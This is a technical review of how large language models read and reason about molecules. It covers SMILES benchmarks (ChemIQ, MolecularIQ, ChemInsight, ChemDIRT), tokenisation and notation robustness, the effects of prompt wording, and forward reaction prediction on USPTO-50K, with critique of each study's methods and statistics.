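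Several of these weaknesses soon disappeared. *GPT-5 achieves state-of-the-art chemical intelligence*, a post by Runcie on his research group's blog, Blopig, reports that GPT-5 scored 70.2% when he tested it on the day he got access. It was almost perfect at counting carbons and rings, and it made one mistake in 108 shortest-path questions, half of which use randomised strings. On the hardest task, finding a structure from two-dimensional NMR spectra, GPT-5 and o3-mini each solved 3 of 50, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had solved 10.

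Open models have also caught up. The *ChemSets Leaderboard*, from the ML-JKU machine learning group at Johannes Kepler University Linz, lists ChemIQ scores of 65.6% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and 65.5% for Qwen3 235B. The eight chemistry-specialised models on the same list scored between 0.7% and 13.1%. ChemIQ's counting and path questions no longer distinguish the leading models, and most of its remaining difficult questions require more than reading a string.

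### MolecularIQ

The Linz group's newer test, MolecularIQ, is harder. Bartmann and colleagues took 849 molecules from the PubChem database and wrote 5,111 questions about them. They left out molecules from the evaluation sets of ChemIQ and several chemistry models. The questions cover 30 features, from ring sizes to functional groups, and come in three kinds:

- *Counting*: how many rings does this molecule have?
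- *Indexing*: which atoms belong to them?
- *Generation*: write a molecule that meets these requirements.

Most features appear in both counting and indexing questions about the same molecule, so a model's correct count can be compared with the atoms it names. The team tested 38 open-weight models, 27 general-purpose and 11 specialised in chemistry. The table gives some of their scores, in percent.

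| Model | Overall | Counting | Indexing | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B, high effort | 47.5 | 46.8 | 42.5 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3 235B | 39.2 | 37.1 | 34.5 | 46.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 37.1 | 36.4 | 30.2 | 45.5 |
| GPT-OSS 120B, low effort | 15.9 | 17.1 | 10.7 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (no reasoning) | 9.1 | 11.1 | 1.9 | 14.7 |
| ChemDFM-R 14B (chemistry) | 8.7 | 12.9 | 2.8 | 10.5 |
| ether0 24B (chemistry) | 6.5 | 3.2 | 0.1 | 17.5 |

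Reasoning effort mattered more than model size. GPT-OSS 20B scored 35.8% at high effort, while GPT-OSS 120B scored 26.5% at medium effort.

Llama 3.3 lost most of its score when the task changed from counting to indexing, which requires naming the atoms involved, so many of its correct counts probably came from shortcuts or luck. The strongest reasoning models lost much less. Across the ten best models, 44% of the matched single-request counts were right, and in three quarters of those cases the model also named the right atoms. Bartmann and colleagues conclude that most of the models' correct counts are based on the structure, which seems fair, though a quarter may not be. In another 9% of cases, a model named the right atoms but got the count wrong, which suggests that chance still plays a part.

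Scores also varied a lot by feature. GPT-OSS 120B got 87% of single counting questions about composition right, such as the number of carbon or halogen atoms, but only 42% of those about rings, branch points and other features of the bare graph. Unlike rings and branch points, composition can mostly be read off the letters. But some failures may be disagreements over definitions. Rotatable bonds were among the hardest features to count, and chemists don't all agree on which bonds qualify.

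The relatively high generation scores are less impressive than they look, because any molecule that meets the requirements counts as correct. A model asked for a secondary amine can write `CCNCC` from memory. Accuracy fell steeply when few molecules in PubChem had the requested combination of features.

#### Larger molecules and several requests

The team sorted its molecules by the Bertz index, a measure of complexity that rises with size, branching and the variety of atoms. On counting and indexing, GPT-OSS 120B scored 55% for the simplest group and 35% for the most complex, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 51% and 21%. *Back to Basics* (2026) also reports that errors in counting atoms and bonds grow with the correct count, and attributes the errors to models' difficulty with exact numbers and to longer strings with more rings and branches. Part of that growth is expected, because an error of two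 is proportionally smaller in a count of 40 than in a count of 10.

Asking for several things at once lowered scores even more. Some of this drop is expected, because an answer counts as correct only if every part is right. If a model gets single requests right with probability p, and the parts are independent, it should get all n parts right with probability pⁿ.

| Requests in one question | GPT-OSS 120B, measured | Expected from 0.615ⁿ |
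|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 | 46.7% | 37.8% |
| 3 | 36.8% | 23.3% |
| 5 | 21.2% | 8.8% |

The model did better on combined requests than it would have if its success on each request were independent. Bartmann and colleagues take this to mean that working on several requests together helps with each one. The table alone can't establish that, because a molecule that is easy for one request tends to be easy for most others. Suppose a model correctly answered every question about half of the molecules and 23% of the questions about the rest. It would score 61.5% on single requests and 53% on pairs, even if working on one request didn't help with the other.

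Their comparison of matched questions is better evidence. When the team added a second request to a counting question, the ten best models' answers about the original feature changed from wrong to right in 16% of cases and from right to wrong in 6%. Perhaps the extra request leads a model to write out more of the structure before it answers. Models did worse when requirements were added to generation tasks, since each new requirement restricts which molecules are acceptable.

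#### Chemistry-specialised models

The best of the 11 chemistry models, ChemDFM-R, scored 8.7%. Comparing these models with GPT-OSS 120B is a little unfair, because most were built from small general-purpose models without reasoning. It is fairer to compare each one with its base model. Of the ten chemistry models compared this way, eight did worse than their base model, LlaSMol was level with its own, and only ChemDFM-R clearly improved, from 6.6% to 8.7%.

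Some of the loss comes from giving the wrong type of answer, which has little to do with chemistry. On average, chemistry models gave the right type (a whole number, a list of atoms or a valid string) 18 percentage points less often than their base models. In the most extreme case, ether0 gave a number for 9% of the counting questions and almost never gave a list of atoms, but it wrote a valid molecule for 79% of the generation questions and beat its base model on them. Its overall score was low mostly because it could no longer answer in other forms.

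Format also affected the leading models, but less. GPT-OSS 120B gave an answer of the right type 86% of the time, and about 55% of those answers were correct. Most of its failures were therefore answers of the right type that were wrong.

#### Randomised, Kekulé and renumbered strings

Each molecule in MolecularIQ comes in one of four notations, chosen at random. The table shows the scores of three of the best models on each notation, in percent.

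| Task and model | Canonical | Canonical, Kekulé | Randomised | Randomised, Kekulé |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, GPT-OSS 120B | 49.5 | 42.5 | 47.2 | 41.7 |
| Counting, Qwen3 235B | 38.0 | 36.5 | 39.2 | 27.5 |
| Counting, DeepSeek-R1 | 37.6 | 33.6 | 38.5 | 28.7 |
| Indexing, GPT-OSS 120B | 47.2 | 36.5 | 43.6 | 28.9 |
| Indexing, Qwen3 235B | 38.5 | 25.6 | 37.5 | 20.4 |
| Indexing, DeepSeek-R1 | 34.6 | 18.9 | 33.8 | 14.4 |

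Bartmann and colleagues found large drops in performance with the Kekulé form, especially in indexing, where DeepSeek-R1 lost almost half its score. Randomising alone made little difference, and Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 counted slightly better on randomised strings than on canonical ones. These results do not quite support the paper's claim that performance drops under every change of notation for all ten leading models. The large drop on ChemIQ under randomised strings probably came from its shortest-path task, where canonical strings allowed a shortcut.

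Kekulé strings don't mark aromatic rings, so the reader has to work out which rings are aromatic. The paper gives examples of models that used lower-case letters as the test for aromaticity, which fails when the letters are capitals. The columns also compare different molecules. A molecule without an aromatic ring has no separate Kekulé form, so the Kekulé groups may contain harder molecules. This could explain some of the gap, but probably not a loss of half.

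Renumbering the rings is a cleaner test because the questions stay the same. The team replaced the ring digits with random numbers from 1 to 100, which leaves the molecule and the order of its atoms unchanged. On counting, Qwen3 235B's score barely changed (33.6% to 33.0%), but GPT-OSS 120B at high effort fell from 43.7% to 40.0%, and GPT-OSS 20B fell from 36.1% to 19.5%. The drop may partly reflect unfamiliar syntax, because ring numbers above 9 need a percent sign in SMILES, as in `c%42ccccc%42`, and this form is much rarer in training data.

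The tests don't show how newer models would do. ML-JKU's *MolecularIQ Leaderboard* lists the same 38 models, with GPT-OSS 120B in first place. It includes no closed models and none released in 2026. GPT-OSS 120B came within five points of GPT-5 on ChemIQ, so MolecularIQ would probably have been hard for GPT-5 too. Newer models could do much better.

### Giving the model the graph

If models fail because they misparse the string, they should do better when given the atoms and bonds as a list. *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models* (2026) introduces one such format, MolJSON. It gives every atom a label and an element, and every bond the labels of its two atoms, so the model doesn't have to match brackets or pair ring digits. An older format, Chemical Markup Language (CML), does much the same.

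*Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* compares nine formats on 16 models. The two that list atoms and bonds explicitly, CML and MolJSON, did best on most tasks that depend on structure. When counting the atoms that can take part in hydrogen bonds, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 81% with SMILES and 98% with CML, and the small Qwen3-4B went from 30% to 79%. Most of GPT-5.4-Mini's errors on this task therefore seem to come from misreading the string rather than from a lack of chemical knowledge. Familiarity can't explain the good results with MolJSON, because the format appeared after all of these models.

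Having to infer hydrogens may be a separate obstacle. MolJSON leaves out nearly all of them, and it was not among the best formats with any model for counting hydrogen-bond donors, which are atoms with a hydrogen they can share. But it was among the best with 13 of the 16 models for counting acceptors, which need no hydrogen.

*MoleCode unlocks structural intelligence in large language models* (2026) reports that another explicit format gives frontier models a similar benefit. The gains were largest for unfamiliar molecules, large structures and polymers with many repeating units. A leading model has little to gain on a small, well-known molecule like aspirin.

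### ChemInsight

Hu, Zou and colleagues (2026) draw a more pessimistic conclusion in *ChemInsight*. They wrote 203 hard questions, mostly in organic chemistry, and grouped them into 50 bundles. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, earned 27.8% of the points, a measure they call the scope score, and GPT-5 came second with 21.5%. Chemistry majors at leading universities, whom they call human experts, scored 36.3%. The paper does not report how many took part or under what conditions.

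They also give a depth score, which rewards a model for finishing a whole bundle of linked questions. For a bundle in which the model earned S points and completed a share ω, it is

depth = 2S sin³(πω/2)

A model that completes half of a bundle gets about 18% of the depth points it would get for finishing it. Gemini 3 Pro's depth score was 10.7%. Depth scores somewhat understate the models' progress, because models can earn depth points on only 23 of the 50 bundles, but the team divides by twice the points of all 50.

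*ChemInsight* mainly claims that understanding and writing SMILES is the primary bottleneck. It reports that scores on questions with a SMILES answer explain about 82% of the variance in the overall score, but those questions make up a large part of that score. Questions that involve generating a structure carry 172 of the 262 points, so a model that does well on them will almost always do well overall. They also account for all of Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5, which earned more points on the rest.

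The questions with SMILES answers also test much more than the ability to read and write SMILES. In one sample question, a molecule with a triple bond next to a three-membered ring is treated with a gold catalyst and an oxidising agent, and the model must give the product. To do this, it has to work out that the small ring expands to four members. A model that gets the reaction wrong will fail even if it reads and writes SMILES perfectly.

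Hu and colleagues tried to separate these skills with 50 simpler questions. Given a compound's common name, models produced the right IUPAC name in 45% to 79% of cases and the right SMILES string in 29% to 57%. This is better evidence that models have trouble with SMILES, but it tests writing SMILES rather than reading it, because the model starts from a word such as "quinine" and has to recall the structure.

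The models were also no longer the newest when the results came out. The paper cites a document updated in May 2026, when GPT-5 was nine months old, Gemini 3 Pro was six months old, and OpenAI had moved on to the GPT-5.4 series. Even GPT-5's results count against a general failure to read SMILES. It found the shortest path through a molecule almost every time in ChemIQ, yet it earned only 8% of the points for generating structures in ChemInsight. The low ChemInsight scores probably reflect difficulty predicting the reaction and writing an unfamiliar product more than misreading the SMILES string.

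## Changes of notation and wording that should not change the answer

A model that reads one SMILES string correctly can still make mistakes when a user writes the molecule another way or rephrases the question. *What can Large Language Models do in chemistry?* (2023) warned that byte-pair encoding can cut SMILES strings into pieces that don't match the structure, and that models may fail to recognise that two different strings represent the same molecule. Later studies have measured how much the tokens, the model's internal activity and its answers change.

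### One molecule, different tokens

A byte-pair tokeniser learns a list of merges and applies them in order to each new string. Suppose a tokeniser has learned only five merges, in this order: `c`+`c`, `cc`+`cc`, `C`+`c`, `c`+`1` and `C`+`C`. The table shows how it splits three strings for toluene, a benzene ring with a methyl group.

| String | Tokens | Share changed |
|---|---|---|
| `Cc1ccccc1` | `Cc` · `1` · `cccc` · `c1` | |
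| `c1ccccc1C` | `c1` · `cccc` · `c1` · `C` | 67% |
| `CC1=CC=CC=C1` | `CC` · `1` · `=` · `CC` · `=` · `CC` · `=` · `C` · `1` | 92% |

In the first string, the methyl carbon is next to a ring carbon, so the two merge. In the second, it follows a digit and stays separate. The third string is the Kekulé form, which has no lower-case letters, so four of the five merges do not apply.

The last column compares each string with the first. If a token occurs m times in one string and n times in the other, then

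share changed = 1 − Σ min(m, n) / Σ max(m, n)

where both sums run over all the tokens. Heidenreich used this measure on rewritten strings for samples of 10,000 molecules. These are the results for molecules from PubChem, with tokenisers that had a target vocabulary of 1,024 tokens.

| Rewriting | Byte-pair encoding | Unigram-LM |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical form from another toolkit, OpenBabel | 23% | 12.5% |
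| Randomised SMILES | 37% | 19% |
| Kekulé form | 40.5% | 47.5% |
| All hydrogens written out | 81% | 67% |

Even a switch between two toolkits' canonical forms changes nearly a quarter of the byte-pair tokens. Unigram-LM is more stable under most rewritings because it scores each piece separately. Byte-pair encoding applies its merges in a fixed order, and a new neighbour can change which merge comes first. Neither figure includes changes in token order, so the table understates how much randomising a string changes a model's input.

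A large change in tokens doesn't necessarily mean a large drop in accuracy. Heidenreich describes the Kekulé form as easy for chemical language models even though it changes many tokens, but the leading models on MolecularIQ lost more accuracy on Kekulé strings than on randomised ones. The tokenisers in this study are small and built for chemistry, and a chatbot's tokeniser would give different numbers.

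### Changes inside the model

Tokenisation can't be the only problem, because a model's internal activity also shifts when the tokens stay much the same. In *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026) studied MolFormer, a model trained on SMILES strings. It gives each atom its own token, so rewriting a molecule's string mostly reorders the tokens.

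The team used a sparse autoencoder to break MolFormer's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They took 20,000 molecules, wrote up to five alternative strings for each, and made about 300,000 invalid strings by introducing errors such as a missing ring digit. The features differed more between two valid strings for the same molecule than between a valid string and an invalid copy of it.

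That result is less serious than it seems. The broken strings contained one, two or four errors and mostly kept the original order of atoms, while the alternative strings reordered the whole molecule. So a simple text comparison would probably give the same ranking.

A second experiment shows that position differences in MolFormer's early layers cause much of the disagreement in later layers. Many features in the early layers track a token's position in the string. For 21,545 pairs of equal length, the team replaced the values of these features with those from the canonical string. Doing this in layers 1 and 3 sharply reduced the number of other features that differed strongly in layers 9 and 12. When they also replaced the values in layer 6, only one such feature remained in layer 9 and none in layer 12.

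Kenneth and colleagues point out that MolFormer was trained only on canonical strings, and they suggest adding rewritten strings as a remedy. Their experiment measured internal features and did not test whether MolFormer's predictions changed. General-purpose models also separate notations internally. In *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, the models' encodings of molecules clustered by notation. This clustering alone does not indicate failure, since a model has to identify the notation before it can work out the structure.

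### SMILES strings and IUPAC names

Yan, Chen and Cho (2025), in *Inconsistency of LLMs in Molecular Representations*, gave models the same chemistry questions with molecules written as SMILES strings and as IUPAC names, and measured how often the two answers agreed. The tasks included predicting reaction products, planning syntheses and predicting properties. According to the study's 2024 preprint, the best commercial models then available gave matching answers less than 1% of the time.

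The meaning of such a figure depends on the kind of question. On yes-or-no questions, two unrelated sets of answers often agree by luck. If a model is right with probability a on SMILES strings and b on names, and its errors are independent, the expected agreement is

E = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

With 70% accuracy in both notations, the consistency expected by chance (E) is 58%. Computing (observed − E)/(1 − E) corrects for this, giving 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. When the answer is a molecule, chance agreement is close to zero because there are so many possible wrong answers. Agreement below 1% on such questions mostly means that the models rarely got the right answer in both notations.

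Yan and colleagues then trained models further to make up for the imbalance between notations in the original training data. They also penalized the models for giving an answer different probabilities depending on the notation. Consistency improved but accuracy did not, and they concluded that the two are "orthogonal", or independent.

The independence of consistency and accuracy is a useful warning for developers, but it can't hold at every level of accuracy. A model with accuracies a and b in two notations must answer at least a fraction a + b − 1 of the questions correctly in both. At 90% accuracy in each, its consistency is at least 80%. Consistency and accuracy can vary freely only while a model is often wrong, as the tested models were. Training a model to be consistent can simply teach it to give the same wrong answer in both notations.

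Baker, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) compared the accuracy of four general-purpose models, among them GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, on property prediction with five notations. On some tasks, IUPAC names and InChI worked better than SMILES. Part of the advantage may come from memorization. The questions came from public datasets that were probably in the models' training data, and a compound's name is more likely than its SMILES string to appear next to its properties in ordinary text.

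In *Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs*, all 16 models matched molecules to written descriptions best when the molecules were given as IUPAC names. However, the descriptions often contain fragments of systematic names, so a model can get some answers right by matching words.

The same study compared canonical and randomised SMILES. Over 176 combinations of model and score, canonical strings were among the best notations in 66 and randomised strings in 38. The gap was largest when models had to recognise two forms of a molecule that differ only by a hydrogen ion. On this task, canonical strings were among the best with 12 of the 16 models, and randomised strings with one. This is probably because the canonical strings of two such forms are almost identical, so a model can compare them character by character. ChemIQ's shortest-path questions allowed a similar shortcut.

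### ChemDIRT: four wordings of the same task

The broadest test of wording in chemistry is ChemDIRT, which Inae and colleagues released in August 2026. It has 4,484 examples in 33 settings, each a task in a particular input format. The tasks range from counting rings to predicting reactions. Of the 23 models tested, 20 have open weights and three are closed: Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna.

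For most tasks, the team had GPT-5 Pro write ten versions of the prompt, checked by hand that all ten asked for the same thing, and used the first four. They also gave some tasks in both SMILES and IUPAC form, which made eight conditions. Other tasks, such as open questions and yield prediction, had only one wording.

The largest swings in accuracy came on ClinTox, a set of 148 drug molecules labelled by whether they failed clinical trials because of toxicity.

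| Model | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Average of four wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 9.5% | 90.5% | 51.5% |
| Falcon | 9.5% | 82.4% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23.6% | 89.9% | 67.7% |

#### A label that switches with the wording

Llama 3's lowest and highest scores add up to exactly 100%, as they would if the model gave every molecule the same label and the wording decided which label. The label counts support this explanation. Models that seem to give every drug the same label, such as ChemLLM, score either 90.5% or 9.5%, which correspond to 134 and 14 of the 148 molecules, presumably the non-toxic and the toxic drugs.

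Llama 3 therefore seems to have called every drug non-toxic under one wording and toxic under another. It can't have been far from this, because a model that answers every question and gets only 14 right must call at least 120 of the 134 non-toxic drugs toxic. The reported average and standard deviation imply that the other two wordings gave accuracies of about 89% and 17%, so two wordings pushed Llama 3 strongly towards one label and two towards the other.

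Llama 3's average of 51.5% therefore does not measure how much it knows about toxicity. A better score is *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's accuracy on toxic drugs and its accuracy on non-toxic ones. Any model that repeats one label scores 50%. Testers also need to report consistency, because balanced accuracy would not reveal the instability: Llama 3 would score 50% under both extreme wordings while changing all of its answers.

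GPT-5.6 Luna is a less extreme case. Its scores correspond to 35 and 133 correct answers, so at least 98 molecules went from right to wrong between the best and worst wordings. The average and standard deviation imply scores of roughly 71% and 87% for the other two wordings, so one wording caused most of the drop. Even under the best wording, Luna got one fewer molecule right than a model that calls every molecule non-toxic.

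The wordings may also differ slightly in meaning. One question is whether the compound failed clinical trials because of toxicity, and another is whether it "exhibits clinical trial toxicity". Many approved drugs cause toxic effects in trials without failing, so a careful chemist could answer no to the first and yes to the second. This might explain part of Luna's swing, but it doesn't justify giving 148 different molecules the same label.

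#### Swings on other tasks

Luna was also the least stable of the closed models, both at predicting whether a molecule enters the brain and at balancing chemical equations. The next table gives the average accuracy and the standard deviation across the four wordings for each task.

| Model | Entry into the brain | Balancing equations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.9% ± 3.7 | 87.5% ± 4.3 |
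| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80.9% ± 2.3 | 59.5% ± 5.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.5% ± 8.9 | 74.5% ± 20.3 |

Claude and Gemini were fairly stable, but when predicting whether molecules enter the brain, they scored only three or four points above the 77% that a model would get by always giving the more common label. On balancing equations, Falcon's score ranged from 40% to 91% depending on the wording, so this older open model could score above or below Claude. ChemDIRT's fourth yes-or-no set, on activity against HIV, is harder to interpret. The paper reports ChemLLM's score on the 100 selected molecules as 95% in one table and 70% in another.

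Changing the notation also affected scores, though usually less. The chemistry model Kale-Chem scored 27 points higher with IUPAC names than with SMILES when judging whether two representations showed the same molecule, while Llama 2 scored 13 points lower with names when comparing molecules for similarity. Drawings caused a larger drop. Claude Sonnet 5 predicted the product of a reaction correctly in 50% of cases from SMILES strings and in 11% from images, although it converted drawings of single molecules into the correct SMILES string 63% of the time.

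### Models trained for chemistry

Chemistry training made models better at particular tasks, but not generally more robust. Inae and colleagues found that ChemDFM-R converted 78% of IUPAC names into the correct SMILES string, but correctly answered only 4% of short open questions and 23% of true-or-false questions. RetroDFM-R was the best model at predicting a product's starting materials, with 68.5% exact matches, but it gave no usable answers when asked to name molecules and scored 1% on the true-or-false questions.

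Guessing would give a score of about 50%, so ignorance alone can't explain RetroDFM-R's 1%. The model must have given answers that the grader couldn't use, and the same problem may have lowered ChemDFM-R's score of 23%. Some of what looks like lost general knowledge is therefore a lost ability to answer in the requested form, as it was for several chemistry models on MolecularIQ.

ChemDFM-R looked stable on ClinTox, averaging 90.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. But calling every drug non-toxic gives 90.5%, so the result shows almost no skill at telling toxic drugs from safe ones.

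*Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* shows that chemistry training can tie a model closely to one notation. With SMILES strings, ChemDFM-R matched molecules to descriptions 80% of the time, compared with 27% for Qwen2.5-14B, the general-purpose model it was built from. But ChemDFM-R produced no valid molecules when it had to write them in CML, MolJSON or InChI. GPT-5.4-Mini also did worse outside SMILES, but it could still write some valid molecules in CML and MolJSON. The study suggests that training data dominated by SMILES caused ChemDFM-R to lose other skills, a loss that testing only on SMILES would not reveal.

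### Short answers and missing reasoning

ChemDIRT limits reasoning models to 256 tokens and other models to 128, so some of the closed models' scores may not reflect their ability. Claude Sonnet 5 counted carbon atoms correctly only 13% of the time, averaged over all wordings and both notations. GPT-5, released almost a year earlier, was nearly perfect on ChemIQ's carbon-counting questions when it had enough tokens to reason. The two tests use different molecules, and ChemIQ uses no IUPAC names, but these differences hardly explain such a large gap.

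The molecular weight results also suggest that something went wrong. Claude Sonnet 5's typical relative error was 0.97, close to the error of 1 that a model would get by always answering zero, while GPT-5.6 Luna's was 0.12. A model as capable as Claude Sonnet 5 can roughly estimate molecular weights, so the grader was probably picking up a small number, such as an atom count, from unfinished working. Luna got 25% of the true-or-false questions right, half of what guessing would give, which also suggests missing or unusable answers.

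These problems don't undermine the finding about Llama 3, because cut-off answers would not produce scores that match the two label counts so exactly. Cut-off answers could have contributed to Luna's low score on ClinTox, if one wording led it to start explaining before it gave a label. ChemDIRT is therefore good evidence of how the models perform when they answer quickly and briefly, but weak evidence of what they can do with more time.

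It also leaves out the largest models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is a small, cheap version, and OpenAI and Anthropic have stronger models than Luna and Sonnet. For large models with full reasoning, the best evidence is about notation and is fairly reassuring. GPT-5 had almost no trouble with the randomised strings in ChemIQ, and GPT-OSS 120B at high effort lost only a few points on randomised strings in MolecularIQ, though it lost more on Kekulé forms. In smaller models, reasoning doesn't completely remove the effect of notation. GPT-5.4-Mini, which can reason, still counted hydrogen-bonding atoms much better from CML than from SMILES.

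There is less evidence on wording, because Faghih and colleagues tested rewording outside chemistry. It would be easy to test this directly by giving GPT-5.6 Luna the four ClinTox wordings at each of the reasoning levels that Nam and colleagues used, with no tight limit on length. More reasoning might well make the model's labels more stable, but it would improve accuracy less, because whether a drug fails a trial also depends on the dose, the patients and the disease, none of which appear in a SMILES string.

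Users can run a small version of this check themselves. *Question Rephrasing for Quantifying Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024) proposes asking a model about the same molecule in several equivalent SMILES strings and treating disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong. Agreement is less informative, because a model that labels every drug non-toxic will give the same answer for every string. Adding a few molecules whose known answers differ from one another would expose this problem.

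## Predicting reaction products and keeping a correct answer under challenge

A user who doubts an answer can reword the question or tell the model that it is wrong. A robust model should keep a correct answer even when told it is wrong, because the user's opinion doesn't change the chemistry. The most detailed test of this in chemistry comes from a Stanford University study of *forward reaction prediction*, the task of naming a reaction's main product from the starting materials and reagents.

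### From acetic acid and ethanol to ethyl acetate

When a chemist warms acetic acid, `CC(=O)O`, with ethanol, `CCO`, and a little sulfuric acid, they form ethyl acetate, a common solvent. To predict this, a chemist or a model has to:

1. Find the groups that can react. These are the acid group of acetic acid and the OH group of ethanol.
2. Choose the transformation. In warm acid the two groups join to form an ester. At higher temperatures, two ethanol molecules can combine into diethyl ether instead.
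3. Account for every atom. C₂H₄O₂ + C₂H₆O gives C₄H₈O₂ + H₂O, so a molecule of water must leave.
4. Write the product, as `CCOC(C)=O` or any equivalent string.

The second step is often the hardest. Schwaller, Laino and colleagues (2018) point out in *Molecular Transformer* that reactants usually have more than one reactive group, and that nearby groups affect which one reacts.

*Retrosynthesis* is the same problem in reverse, and it often has several right answers. Ethyl acetate can be made from acetic acid and ethanol, from acetyl chloride and ethanol, or from sodium acetate and bromoethane. *Retrosynthetic reaction prediction using neural sequence-to-sequence models* (Liu, Ramsundar and colleagues, 2017) shows three sets of starting materials that all give the amino acid phenylalanine. A grader that accepts only the recorded set marks the other two wrong, which is why *ReTRACE* (2026)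 calls exact match a conservative measure for this task. Exact match is fairer in forward prediction because one product usually dominates.

### USPTO-50K and its missing reagents

The Stanford team used USPTO-50K, which *RetroDFM-R* (2025) describes as 50,016 manually curated reactions from US patents of 1976 to 2016. More than half of the reactions either attach carbon groups to atoms such as nitrogen and oxygen or are acylations, which mostly make amides and esters. Only about 2% build a ring containing an atom other than carbon. *Models Matter* (2023) found that methods developed on this small, uniform dataset did not transfer to larger and more diverse ones.

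The records also leave out much of each reaction. Vogel, Noordsij and colleagues (2026), in *CompleteRXN*, write the ethyl acetate reaction in full as

`CCO.CC(=O)O>O=S(=O)(O)O>CC(=O)OCC.O`

with the starting materials before the first arrow, sulfuric acid between the arrows, and both products at the end. In the larger patent collection behind USPTO-50K, they found that only about 4.8% of reactions have the same atoms on both sides, mostly because patents rarely mention by-products such as water. USPTO-50K goes further and drops the sulfuric acid as well. When Liu and colleagues prepared the data, they removed every *reagent*, in the strict sense of a substance that contributes no atoms to the product.

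They were working on retrosynthesis, where missing reagents do little harm because the model only has to name the molecules that supply the product's atoms. In forward prediction, the reagent can determine the product. For example, 3-nitroacetophenone, `CC(=O)c1cccc([N+](=O)[O-])c1`, has a ketone and a nitro group. Sodium borohydride reduces the ketone to an alcohol, while tin and hydrochloric acid reduce the nitro group to an amine. Without the reagents, the questions for these two reactions are identical even though the products differ.

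For other reactions, removing the reagents makes the task easier, because every molecule still listed ends up at least partly in the product, and a model can learn to rely on this. *Dataset Bias in the Natural Sciences* (2021) points out that a chemist planning a new reaction doesn't have that information. It cites an earlier result in which labelling the reagents raised a model's accuracy by 6%.

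Exact match on USPTO-50K therefore rewards a model for writing the one product that the patent reported, including its handedness. The atom accounting in step 3 matters only if it affects the product the model writes. An answer of ethyl acetate plus water would count as wrong, because the grader compares the whole string and every reference in the dataset is a single molecule.

### When models answer "no reaction"

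*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues, 2026) reports zero-shot tests of three large models on the dataset's 5,000 test reactions, run in August and September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got 78.7% right, OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra got 63.0%, and Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 got 57.4%. Kimi K3 ran at low reasoning effort, so its score may understate its ability. The table gives percentage scores for some of the reaction classes.

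| Reaction class | Test reactions | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6-Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acylation | 1,107 | 90.3 | 92.3 | 82.7 |
| Forming carbon–carbon bonds | 536 | 88.2 | 89.0 | 81.9 |
| Forming rings with other atoms | 103 | 69.9 | 75.7 | 44.7 |
| Deprotection | 824 | 81.3 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| Reduction | 457 | 41.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Oxidation | 55 | 38.2 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

GPT-6-Astra was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 on the first three classes and far behind on the last three, which were reductions, oxidations and deprotections. A deprotection removes a temporary group that a chemist attached earlier to shield part of the molecule. A reagent usually drives these three kinds of reaction, but nearly all the reduction prompts, all the oxidation prompts and 702 of the 824 deprotection prompts listed the starting material followed by "No reagents".

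Given such a prompt, GPT-6-Astra and Kimi K3 usually returned the starting material unchanged, in effect answering that no reaction occurs. GPT-6-Astra did this 1,182 times in the three classes, almost two thirds of its errors on the test. Claude Opus 5 did it 11 times. Without these classes, Claude Opus 5 would score 83.4%, GPT-6-Astra 82.5% and Kimi K3 72.9%. Nearly all of the 16-point gap between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6-Astra therefore comes from how they handle a missing reagent.

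Aneesh and colleagues call these answers genuine errors. When they regraded them, ignoring salts, handedness and the position of mobile hydrogens, Kimi K3's score on reductions rose only from 2.6% to 2.8%. This rules out notation as the problem, but it doesn't show that the models lack the chemical knowledge. A ketone doesn't turn into an alcohol on its own, and the models were told that there were no reagents, not that the patent record had left them out. Kimi K3 could also explain such reactions when given the product, although explaining a known result is easier than predicting it.

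However, the prompt asked for the product of "the chemical reaction", which implies that a reaction occurred. Claude Opus 5 used that hint well. Deprotections are fairly easy to guess because chemists attach protecting groups to remove them later. Reductions are harder because a molecule often has several groups that some reagent could reduce.

On balance, the "no reaction" answers result mostly from gaps in the data. They are reasonable given the chemistry in the prompt, even though they poorly predict what a patent reported. A chemist would probably want the model to ask which reagent was used, but the test gave no credit for asking. Aneesh and colleagues acknowledge that the test penalises zero-shot models for declining to infer a missing reagent, and they recommend repeating it on data with full reaction conditions.

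### Three stages of training

Aneesh and colleagues mainly set out to train smaller open models, called Resonance, to predict reaction products. They started from two of Alibaba's Qwen models, with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and trained each in three stages.

In the first stage, Kimi K3 wrote a short explanation of each of the 40,000 training reactions, given the reaction and its product. The Qwen models then learned to produce the explanation followed by the product. In the second stage, each model answered every training question eight times and trained on its own correct answers. For the 27B model, the team weighted this data towards reactions the model solved only sometimes and supplied the product for the few it never solved.

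The third stage used *direct preference optimisation*, which trains a model on pairs of answers. The team drew 16 answers to each question and paired a correct one with the wrong one whose product was most similar to the recorded product. Let r⁺ be the probability of the correct answer under the model in training, divided by its probability under the stage-two model, and r⁻ the same ratio for the wrong answer. Training reduces the average of

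loss = −log σ(0.1 × (log r⁺ − log r⁻)) − 0.2 × m

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and m is the average log-probability of the tokens in the correct answer. The first term falls as the model shifts probability from the wrong answer to the correct one. The second keeps the correct answer from becoming less likely along the way.

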